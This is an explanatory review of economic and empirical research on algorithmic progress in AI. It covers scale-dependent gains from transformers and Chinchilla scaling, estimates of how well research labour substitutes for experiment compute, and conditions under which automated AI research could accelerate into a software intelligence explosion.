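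Byrnes's remaining categories are data and methods that give models new abilities, such as training on human feedback, reasoning at length before answering, and handling images. He doesn't think efficiency captures what these methods add. No amount of extra compute would have taught GPT-3 to interpret a photograph, so there is no sensible figure for the compute saved. One reply to the essay was that many of these methods do save compute, because a small model trained with them can match a larger one trained without them. This comparison works for tasks the larger model could already do.

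### When algorithm and data work only together

It can be hard to tell which of the changes between two models mattered, even when all the changes are known. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute. The commenter who raised the utilisation figures saw this as a sign of better algorithms. Byrnes answered that Gopher was trained on about 20 times as much text from books, which could explain the gap equally well. An experiment that swapped the datasets could settle the disagreement.

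Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, which Byrnes puts among the methods that efficiency doesn't capture, is harder to classify. The model attempts problems that a program can check, such as sums with known answers or code with tests, and the training algorithm makes successful approaches more likely. Much of models' recent progress in mathematics and programming came from this method. It requires a suitable algorithm and a large supply of problems. The model also has to solve some of the problems at the start, or it never earns a reward. Millidge attributes that initial ability partly to better data in earlier training.

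Suppose a model scores 20% on a mathematics test. Adding either new training problems or a new algorithm leaves the score at 20%, but adding both raises it to 60%. Whichever is added second appears to have produced the whole 40-point gain. Shapley values give each 20 points. That is a reasonable way to share credit, but a forecaster who expected the algorithm to add 20 points without the new problems would be wrong, because it adds nothing on its own.

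Sometimes the training algorithm produces the data. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go from games it played against itself. Some researchers therefore count synthetic data as algorithmic progress, while Byrnes counts it as data.

### Past shares and future research effort

These choices can make the share credited to algorithms small or large. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats such measurable questions about the past as stand-ins for the question people ultimately care about, whether algorithms alone could cause a takeoff. That depends partly on how much research each past gain took.

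Slow algorithmic progress in the past is compatible with a fully automated loop that either accelerates or slows down, depending on how fast research grew. Byrnes estimates that learning algorithms improve by 30% a year, one of the lowest rates proposed. At that rate, efficiency doubles 0.38 times a year. If cumulative research on these algorithms grew by 60% a year, about as fast as OpenAI's staff according to a figure that Whitfill and colleagues cite, it doubled 0.68 times a year. The returns to research, r, would then be about 0.56, and the loop would slow down. If cumulative research grew by only 20% a year, r would be about 1.4, and the loop would accelerate.

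Even at the lower value of r, a sharp rise in research effort could greatly increase efficiency. If automated researchers multiplied all the research done so far by 100, and r stayed at 0.56, efficiency would rise about 13-fold, which would take about ten years at 30% a year. This assumes that the researchers have enough compute to test their ideas and that good ideas don't run out first. We can't verify either assumption from algorithms' share of past progress.

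## Gundlach and colleagues' test (2025): do algorithmic gains depend on scale?

If better algorithms save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, some of the progress that researchers credit to algorithms came from making training runs larger and would not have happened if compute had stayed fixed. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed to predict text equally well fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find the inventions responsible.

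### Removing innovations one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers a network learns) and replaced one component at a time with an older alternative. They measured how much more compute each altered model needed to reach the same prediction error.

| Newer method | Older method | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each processing step | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87-fold |
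| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the parameters | Stochastic gradient descent, a simpler rule | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| Newer schedules for the size of training steps | Older schedules | Less than 1.05-fold |

Multiplying these gains together overstates the total. When the researchers reversed four changes at once, to get close to the original 2017 transformer, the measured loss of efficiency was 1.33-fold, whereas the separate estimates multiply to a 3.55-fold loss. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't fit it. Over the whole period, including the invention of the transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

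Some innovations were too hard to test this way, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other studies. They used gains of 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, 3-fold for better datasets, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into units. This brings the total gain to about 76-fold, which is 290 times smaller than the estimate they were trying to explain.

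### Two lines on a log plot

The missing gains could have come from innovations that save more compute in larger runs. To look for these, Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the design that transformers replaced. An LSTM processes a text in order and keeps a running memory of it, whereas a transformer can process every position in a passage at once during training. The researchers trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers.

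Some prediction error is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly. A graph of the error above that minimum against training compute, with both on logarithmic scales, shows each design as a nearly straight line sloping down to the right.

An innovation that shifts the whole line to the left saves the same factor of compute at every scale, so a method that halves the compute needed at 10^15 FLOP also halves it at 10^25. If an innovation makes the line steeper, the horizontal gap between the old and new lines widens as training runs grow, so it saves a larger factor of compute on larger runs.

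The transformer made the line steeper. In symbols, each line is

avoidable error = a × T^(−α)

where T is training compute, a is a constant and α is the slope. Gundlach and colleagues measured α at 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.089 for the 2017-style transformer. To match a transformer trained with compute T, an LSTM needs compute proportional to T^(0.089/0.067), or about T^1.33. The saving is therefore proportional to T^0.33, and it roughly doubles each time T grows tenfold. The modern transformer's slope, 0.093, is only slightly steeper, which fits the finding that most later improvements merely shifted the line.

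Suppose nobody invents anything after the transformer, but companies increase their training compute tenfold. A researcher who compares the newest models with LSTMs will find that algorithmic efficiency has doubled, although the algorithm is the same. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers would appear to gain about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs. They assume that mixture-of-experts models have a constant 2-fold saving over ordinary transformers, so the same series would show no gain relative to those.

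### Rebalancing model size and data

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide a training budget between model size and text. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of units of text, so for a fixed budget, a larger model means less text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that text should grow about as fast as the model. Researchers call this "Chinchilla" scaling, after the model DeepMind trained to demonstrate it.

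For a 100-fold increase in compute, the Kaplan rule makes the model about 29 times larger and uses 3.5 times as much text. The Chinchilla formula that Gundlach and colleagues use makes the model 8 times larger and uses 12.5 times as much text. The two rules give similar results at around 10^20 FLOP, but their results differ more as compute increases. The formula implies that switching from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and about 9 at 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

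Gundlach and colleagues calculated this saving without training any models, by assuming that the Chinchilla formula is correct. The saving grows with scale because the old rule wastes more compute as budgets grow, but developers can correct the mistake only once.

### How much of the past gain depended on scale

According to MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the researchers extrapolated to 2 × 10^23 FLOP in the study's first version and called this the 2025 compute frontier. At that scale, the transformer and the rebalancing together accounted for 91% of the total gain. Most of the other innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Together, these reduced it less than 10-fold and accounted for less than 10% of the total gain.

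In the revised version, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The shares below count doublings of efficiency.

| Change | Compute saved | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 8.5 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7-fold | 1.9 | 16% |
| Scale-invariant innovations | 2.6-fold | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | 11.7 | 100% |

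This is still 6.5 times smaller than the original estimate of 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, many small innovations, or slight errors in their slopes could explain the difference.

Although 88% of the progress came from scale-dependent changes, about half the total progress, counted in doublings, would have remained if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The gain from 2017 to 2025 would have been 155-fold, compared with 21,400-fold with growing compute. This is because the transformer also saved compute in small runs. In Forethought's summary of the first version, it cut the compute needed about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 28-fold at 10^17.

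Efficiency doubled about every 7 months on the first figure and about every 13 months on the second. The ratio of these doubling times is close to 9/16, the factor by which Davidson and Houlden multiplied r, so their correction looks about right for the period as a whole. But almost all of the progress at 10^18 FLOP came from the transformer, and Forethought notes that the doubling time would be vastly longer without it. Whether r stays high on fixed compute may therefore depend on finding another invention that improves efficiency as much as the transformer did.

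The same results imply that developers with small compute budgets have gained much less from algorithms than the headline rates suggest. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of perhaps 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP, while a decade of Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, would bring a 32-fold gain.

### Extrapolating from small models

The experiments stop at around 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 estimate extends the lines across another factor of 100,000. Over that distance, a small inaccuracy in a slope produces a large error in the estimate. If the true difference between the LSTM and transformer slopes were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold instead of 3,360-fold, even if the lines still passed through the error measured at 10^16 FLOP. In both cases, the transformer and the rebalancing would still account for most of the gain.

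Cunningham and colleagues say Gundlach and colleagues showed "conclusively" that C = A × T misdescribes past progress. There is strong evidence that the two slopes differ within the range tested, but the size of the difference at the frontier is much less certain. Current training runs, which a policy proposal cited by Forethought puts at about 10^26 FLOP, are far larger than either version's budget.

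The comparison may also understate how well LSTMs scale. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might make the LSTM's line steeper. Similarly, researchers long considered stochastic gradient descent inherently worse than newer methods for training transformers, until careful tuning nearly closed the gap.

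Other errors could make scale matter more than the study implies. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts designs save 2-fold on compute at every scale, but Forethought cites one study that found a 7-fold saving at 10^22 FLOP and another that found 20-fold at 10^20. The saving grew with compute in both studies. A commenter on *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggested why other estimates are lower. A model that uses an eighth of its experts at a time can save about 3-fold, but only if it trains on three times as much text per active parameter as an ordinary model. A comparison that gives both models the same amount of text per active parameter will miss much of the benefit.

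The study measures text prediction and covers innovations only up to 2023, so it leaves out the more recent gains from reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Forethought suspects that this method also works better at scale, since small models may rarely earn a reward, but knows of no clean measurement. Other innovations may work worse at scale. One study Forethought cites found that filtering the training data helps small runs but harms sufficiently large ones.

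### When algorithms have to wait for compute

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues work out an extreme case of scale dependence. They replace C = A × T with

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller. Algorithmic improvements raise capability as usual until A equals T. Beyond that point they add nothing until somebody increases training compute. With T fixed at 100:

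| Algorithmic efficiency, A | Capability if C = A × T | Capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Capability can't exceed T², which here is 10,000, however good the algorithms become. An automated workforce might raise A from 100 to 1,000 in a month, and then to a million, without producing a more capable model. In this case, r could be above 1 for algorithmic efficiency without a takeoff in capability.

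Now suppose A is already 1,000 and T doubles to 200. Capability rises from 10,000 to 40,000, because the extra compute is useful in itself and also lets developers use existing algorithms that need it. A researcher who assumes C = A × T would divide capability by compute, get a result that rises from 100 to 200, and conclude that algorithms had become twice as good, even though none had changed. The historical record could therefore show fast algorithmic progress until compute stopped growing, and none afterwards.

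The capped model also limits the use of scaling laws to measure the feedback loop. Scaling laws measure the effect of compute, which matches the effect of better algorithms if capability depends only on A × T. But once A exceeds T in the capped model, a 1% rise in compute raises capability by about 2% and a 1% rise in A does nothing, so researchers can no longer infer the effect of better algorithms from scaling laws.

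Nobody has shown that real algorithms have such a cap. A steeper line on the log plot isn't a cap, because a better design still helps at any amount of compute. The table is most useful as a limit on how wrong the ordinary formula could be.

### Opposite forecasts from the same result

Readers disagree about what the result implies for a software intelligence explosion. In the discussion of *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, one commenter thought it made an explosion on fixed hardware unlikely, or at least slow, because the improvements other than the two scale-dependent changes are small enough to suggest that researchers already face diminishing returns. Another pointed out that if two changes produced 91% of the gain, nobody knows what a third would do.

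The optimistic reading has some merit because a takeoff would begin from today's compute, not the small runs in the experiments. Holding T at 10^26 FLOP would stop the transformer's advantage over older designs from growing, but researchers could still find another design that improves faster with compute, and at that scale its benefit could be enormous immediately. Forethought extends this argument to algorithms that only become useful above some amount of compute. Each increase in scale may make more of them useful, so a software explosion that began with training runs at 10^32 FLOP might have many more improvements available than one that began at 10^27.

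But this argument is about inventions that might exist. There is evidence of only two slope-changing inventions in more than a decade, and one of them corrected a mistake. Two cases are too few to tell how often automated researchers would find another. The result does weaken forecasts that extend the historical rate of algorithmic progress into a period of fixed compute, because that rate depended on growing compute budgets.

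### Whether research would change direction

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best in large runs because they expected large runs. With compute growing several-fold a year, methods that help only small models soon stop being useful, so researchers had reason to look for methods that would work well at ten times the current scale. They also had little reason to look for algorithms that needed far more compute than anyone owned, and couldn't have tested them.

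If compute stopped growing, companies, or an AI told to improve itself on fixed chips, might look for ways to get more from each run of the present size, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change, where scarcity of an input steers research towards using less of it. On this view, the historical bias towards large scale reflects what researchers were looking for and is weak evidence about which algorithms exist.

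The Chinese company DeepSeek offers a partial test because US export controls limited its access to advanced chips. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, compare its DeepSeek-V3 model with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million hours on H800 chips. Meta used 30.84 million hours on the more powerful H100, about eleven times as many, for a model that performed similarly or worse. DeepSeek used a mixture-of-experts design, a memory-saving form of attention, and lower-precision arithmetic for some calculations.

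As the reply predicts, DeepSeek was short of chips and found ways to use fewer of them. Its chief executive said that the chip bans, rather than money, were the company's problem. But the elevenfold difference doesn't measure how much better its algorithms were. The chips and training data differed, some people doubt DeepSeek's reported hours, and Llama 3.1 405B has a reputation for inefficiency. Part of the saving may also have been catch-up progress, which a whole field with fixed compute couldn't rely on.

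DeepSeek's methods may also depend on scale. Henry Josephson, who worked on *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, wrote in an essay for Epoch AI that the most important of them work best in large models. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. Scarcity seems to have pushed the company to use a large training run more efficiently. That kind of improvement would be enough for a takeoff on today's chips, but it doesn't show that small runs can replace large ones.

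Sanderson and colleagues also trained small versions of GPT-2 at two sizes, with and without particular algorithms. They call an algorithm compute-independent if it brings similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps little or even does harm at low compute but helps a lot at high compute. Three compute-independent methods (layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention, a program that uses a chip's memory more efficiently) together reduced the compute needed about 3.5-fold. The compute-dependent methods they tested made the smaller models worse than the baseline, but matched it as the models grew.

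The compute-dependent methods didn't help at any scale these experiments reached. The evidence for large benefits comes from earlier publications. Sanderson and colleagues used the transformer's original translation results, for instance, to calculate that it gave a 20- to 50-fold saving. Some of their classifications also depend on judgment. For example, they count sparse attention, which lets each word draw on only some of the earlier ones, as compute-dependent mainly because it is most useful for very long texts, which take a lot of compute to process. The 3.5-fold figure isn't directly comparable with the results of Gundlach and colleagues, who point out that FlashAttention saves time and energy without reducing the number of calculations.

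Josephson estimated in his Epoch AI essay that compute-dependent methods had produced perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. Whatever the exact share, it describes algorithms that people found while compute was growing, so neither the experiments nor DeepSeek's success can show what researchers would find if everyone's compute stopped growing.

Compute-dependent gains may also be hard to discover, because researchers may abandon a method that looks ordinary or harmful in small models before anyone tries it at the scale where it works. Davidson has objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though frontier-scale runs have become rarer. Josephson replied that "small" now means something different at a leading company. A test on dozens or hundreds of H100s is small next to GPT-4's training run, but it uses far more compute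 than most researchers had a few years ago and may be large enough to reveal a compute-dependent gain.

The LSTM comparison gives Davidson's side some support. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's steeper slope with models of under 30 million parameters, and their final experiments took three days on eight V100s, a chip several generations old. But they knew which two designs to compare and had years of published advice on tuning one of them. Researchers looking for a successor to the transformer would have to tune and train each candidate at several sizes, and most candidates would fail.

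## Whitfill and Wu's estimate (2025): can research effort replace compute for experiments?

Testing candidate algorithms takes compute, so a company with a fixed number of chips might run out of compute for experiments long before it runs out of ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this the best objection to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

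The objection applies even if no company ever needs a larger final training run. With a vast automated workforce but no new chips, a company can at first cut waste, for example by stopping unpromising trials early. After that, its chips can complete only a limited number of experiments a month. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so each further improvement takes more experiments than the last, and progress slows no matter how many researchers the company has.

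How much a shortage of compute would slow AI research depends on whether more research effort can make up for missing experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to answer this using the spending of four AI companies, but they got opposite answers depending on how they measured compute.

### Labour and compute in one formula

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula in which σ is constant. It combines experiment compute, K, and research labour, L, into a single amount of research effort:

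F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ (gamma) is the weight on compute, and L includes both human and automated researchers. F replaces R, research input, in the equation for algorithmic progress. At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use its limit, K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose K and L both start at 1 and have equal weights, so γ is 0.5. Labour then grows while compute stays fixed:

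| Elasticity, σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | About 250,000 |

With σ at 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L). As L grows, 0.5/L shrinks towards zero but 0.5/K stays fixed, so research effort can never exceed 2K. With σ at 2, the formula becomes (0.5√K + 0.5√L)², which grows without limit as L grows. Davidson and Houlden set σ to 1 in their simulations, between these two cases, with equal weights on K and L.

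Whitfill and Wu then suppose that AI can do everything a human researcher does, which leaves aside the separate bottleneck of tasks that AI can't yet do. In terms of r, the returns to software research, progress on fixed chips then accelerates under these conditions:

| Elasticity | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ) × r > 1 |
| Below 1 | Ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve |

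Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible because, if it held, a fixed team of human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI.

The difference between the first two rows is large enough to reverse a forecast. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. With an elasticity above 1, all of these imply acceleration. Ho and Whitfill also considered an elasticity of exactly 1, and gave compute a weight of about two-thirds because that is roughly its share of research spending at AI companies. Labour's weight is then one-third, which reduces the estimates to between 0.4 and about 0.6, so progress would slow down. The original estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 do not already include a deduction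 for experiment compute, unlike Davidson and Houlden's final figure of 1.2.

### What companies buy when prices change

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from how companies respond to prices. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. If σ is 0.5, a company that minimises its costs will buy about 1.4 times as much compute per researcher, so compute's share of its spending falls. If σ is 1, it will buy twice as much and the share will stay the same. If σ is 2, it will buy four times as much and the share will rise. In symbols,

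ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p is the price of compute. On a graph of these logarithms, σ is the slope of the line.

The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed no research labour in those years, so L is the number of employees. They took staff numbers from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees. They took average pay from financial statements for most of DeepMind's years and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and estimated the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. For the price of compute, they used the cost of renting the chips that each company was probably using at the time.

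None of the companies publishes a yearly figure for experiment compute, so Whitfill and Wu added up the training compute of each company's notable models, using Epoch AI's estimates, and assumed that experiment compute was always a third of the total. The fraction comes from a report by the news outlet The Information that the ratio of OpenAI's research spending to its training spending was 1:3 in 2024. They call this the coarsest of their variables.

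### The same purchases measured two ways

When Whitfill and Wu measured experiment compute in FLOP, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes labour a good substitute for compute. But as companies train larger models, they may also need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. A second version of the model therefore replaces K with the number of experiments a company could run near the frontier:

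E = x × K/T

T is the compute used for training. The value of x is 1 if a useful experiment has to be as large as the training run, and 1,000 if researchers can extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of that size.

With this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is not statistically different from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also grew.

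An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Over some period, wages stay level, the price of a FLOP falls 10-fold, the largest training run grows 1,000-fold, and a company increases its experiment compute per researcher 300-fold. Measured in FLOP, purchases per researcher rise by a much larger factor than the price falls, which implies a σ of about 2.5.

If we instead count experiments the size of the largest training run, each one uses 1,000 times as much compute as before, at a tenth of the price per FLOP, so it costs 100 times as much. The company now runs 30% as many of these experiments per researcher, which implies a σ of about 0.26. If it could easily replace them with more thinking, it would have cut back much further.

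Whitfill and Wu lean towards the second version. They argue that if experiment compute in FLOP were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the equation shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero. This isn't decisive, because the extra variable could make the estimate worse if both versions are wrong. The first version also has better data.

They repeated both estimates with different samples and methods.

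| Sample or method | σ, compute in FLOP | σ, compute relative to the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Excluding 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. But the elasticity of 0.89 in the first column is below 1, which would make labour and compute complements in both versions. If the two had equal weights, unlimited labour could still raise research effort about 300-fold at that elasticity, so that limit might not matter until late in a takeoff.

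### Twenty-seven observations

The main estimates use 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, although the years listed for the four companies add up to 25. Chips became cheaper, training runs grew and companies expanded at the same time, so the effect of prices is hard to separate from that of other changes. Whitfill and Wu warn about this difficulty, about data quality, and about the assumption that σ is constant.

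In the second version, fixing experiment compute at a third of training compute makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although this number is one of the two inputs whose relationship the study is meant to measure. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which probably explains much of the very close fit. Relative prices can then explain only the number of employees, and the estimate near zero means that this number hardly varied with prices once the size of training runs was taken into account.

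Wu's later work suggests that the fraction is wrong. Denain and Wu put final training runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute, so the rest cost about nine times as much as those runs, not a third as much. Their figures for MiniMax and Z.ai imply ratios of about three and seven. The error wouldn't affect the estimates of σ if the ratio were off by the same factor for every company in every year, but the ratio evidently differs between companies, and nobody has published how it changed over the decade.

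The method also assumes that companies could freely choose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute. A company growing as fast as OpenAI may not be able to hire good researchers fast enough at any wage. It might then spend more on compute because it can't spend the money on researchers, which would look like easy substitution in the data.

### Getting more out of each experiment

Before this study, sceptics mostly relied on evidence from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI cited an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. In Forethought's calculation with equal weights, an elasticity of about 0.7 means that unlimited research labour could never make software progress more than about six times as fast. The ceiling depends heavily on the exact value:

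| Elasticity | Greatest possible speedup on fixed compute |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | No limit |

Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful. With unlimited expert thinking, AI researchers could choose more promising ideas, design more informative experiments, improve every program the company runs, and stop each trial as soon as the result was clear. A washing-machine factory has far fewer ways to use extra thought. Forethought therefore prefers a range of 0.83 to 1 for the elasticity. This range relies on judgment and conversations with AI researchers, so a sceptic can assume a lower ceiling.

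The manufacturing estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while a takeoff could increase it by many orders of magnitude. They also mostly measure responses within about a year. Over longer periods, companies can reorganise to make better use of whichever input is plentiful, which tends to raise the elasticity. Forethought argues that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise in days or weeks.

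Most estimates of σ, including Whitfill and Wu's, concern the number of workers, but in a takeoff the researchers would also become more capable. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one, and the median answer was six times. With σ at 0.5, adding median employees could never more than double research effort, so if the guess is even roughly right, making researchers better can achieve things that hiring more of them can't. Eight guesses are weak evidence, though, and they concern differences between people, which span a much narrower range of ability than a takeoff model has to cover.

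The choice of elasticity matters fairly early, even within Forethought's range. With 1,000 times the labour, effort rises 10-fold at an elasticity of 0.83 and 32-fold at 1. With 100,000 times the labour, it rises 20-fold and 316-fold. Forethought concludes that compute probably wouldn't stop an explosion in its early stages but could well do so later. It gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

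### Whether experiments get cheaper

The strongest reply is that a company with a fixed number of chips can still run more experiments as algorithms improve. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, as well as twice as many automated researchers. When both inputs double, F doubles whatever the elasticity is, so the bottleneck disappears and the condition for acceleration returns to r > 1.

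If this is right, Whitfill and Wu's first estimate also needs a correction. It uses the price of a FLOP, but better algorithms made each FLOP more useful, so the price of effective compute fell faster than the price of a FLOP. Correcting for this would bring the estimate of 2.58 closer to 1, though not below it.

Sceptics answer that useful experiments must grow as frontier models improve. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute to train its best model and 900 for research, enough for 900 experiments at 1% of full scale. Its algorithms then become twice as efficient, and it uses the gain to train a better model with the same 100 units. An experiment at 1% of full scale still takes one unit, so the company can still run only 900. It could repeat its old experiments for half a unit each, but those would be scaled to the previous generation of models. In the formula for E, algorithmic efficiency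 multiplies both K and T, so it cancels out.

If the company's number of chips is fixed, its largest training run stops growing in FLOP, so experiments near the frontier don't keep needing more compute as they did between 2014 and 2024. But the company can't run more of these experiments either, even as its automated workforce grows. If σ is close to zero, the constant number of experiments caps research effort.

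A company could try to get around the compute bottleneck by pausing improvements to its best model. It would use each efficiency gain to train equally capable models with less compute, freeing compute for more experiments and more automated researchers. Once it had a very large automated workforce that needed little compute per researcher, it could return to building more capable models. This works only if the compute needed per experiment falls about as quickly as the compute needed per AI researcher. Experiments consist largely of training, whereas AI researchers run on inference, and the efficiency of the two may improve at different rates. With an elasticity of substitution below 1, the input that grows more slowly would limit progress.

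Companies could also avoid the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. Researchers already use scaling laws to predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve these predictions. To remove the bottleneck, though, x has to keep rising as automated researchers get better at extrapolating. If x stays at 1,000, the company gets 1,000 times as many useful experiments as it would if x were 1, but that number doesn't grow over time. Small experiments are also least informative about algorithms whose benefits depend on scale, and Gundlach and colleagues found that these algorithms account for most of the past gain.

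Forethought notes that algorithmic progress doesn't seem to have slowed as experiments near the frontier became rarer, which is evidence against an elasticity near zero with a fixed x. But measured algorithmic efficiency can rise just because training runs get larger, so a slowdown in discovery could have gone unnoticed.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They read the limited data as ruling out a software-driven explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but it isn't clear that experiments do need it.

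### Giving researchers different budgets

Ho and Whitfill concluded in 2025 that better statistics on past progress would add little and that the question needed experiments. Their most direct proposal is to randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare how much each improves an algorithm. Random assignment would avoid a problem with company data, where the organisations with the most compute also tend to attract the best researchers.

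To estimate the elasticity σ, an experimenter would have to vary labour as well. Assuming equal weights, σ would be about 0.5 if ten times the labour on the same compute raised output 1.8-fold, and about 2 if it raised output 4.3-fold. Whitfill and Wu said they planned randomised trials to measure σ.

Ho and Whitfill also suggested testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and measuring how much software progress comes from data. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments and *Pretraining progress is mostly data* have since addressed these two questions, but neither shows how much researchers can discover with a given amount of compute.

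AI agents make such trials easier to run, because an experimenter can give the same agent the same problem many times with different budgets. *RSIGym* (2026) provides an environment for this. The agent has one budget to divide between generating data, training models and evaluating them. When the budget runs out, any training still in progress stops. An experimenter can measure how much additional compute helps by varying only the budget. Also varying the number of agents, or how long they can think, could allow the experimenter to estimate how well labour replaces compute.

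*TasteVal* (2026) comes closer to testing the claim that better researchers need fewer experiments. It compares AI systems with human experts on research taste, the ability to choose worthwhile experiments. An AI researcher decides what to try and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent writes and runs the experiments, so that programming skill isn't mistaken for taste. The researcher has 40 hours on a single H100 chip, and 120 hours of real time, to get the best score it can. If more capable systems consistently score higher with the same 40 hours, then better research decisions can replace some compute, at least at this scale. DeepSeek-V3's reported training run used about 70,000 times as many chip-hours, on a slightly different chip.

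Ho and Whitfill recognised this limitation. Testing whether an algorithm works at the frontier takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still described Whitfill and Wu's findings as inconclusive. They asked AI companies to publish how much compute they use for experiments, in which areas, and how this changes over time. With those figures, researchers could at least stop assuming that experiment compute is always a third of training compute.

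## The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement (2026): how strong the loop is now

Eth and Davidson's condition, r > 1, applies once AI does all the research. AI companies' models already do some of it, so economists can try to measure the feedback loop while people are still part of it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate how much a small gain in the capability of today's models adds to the capability of the next ones. Their rough estimate is that the loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration but is getting stronger.

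### The condition for acceleration

The baseline model holds training compute and human labour fixed. Higher algorithmic efficiency, A, raises capability, C, which in turn raises the rate of algorithmic improvement, dA/dt. Efficiency also affects this rate directly, because past discoveries provide better tools but leave harder problems.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the strength of each link by an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. (This is different from the elasticity of substitution.) They need three:

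- e₁, the response of dA/dt to A, with capability held constant
- e₂, the response of dA/dt to C
- e₃, the response of C to A

Progress accelerates by itself if

e₁ + e₂ × e₃ > 1

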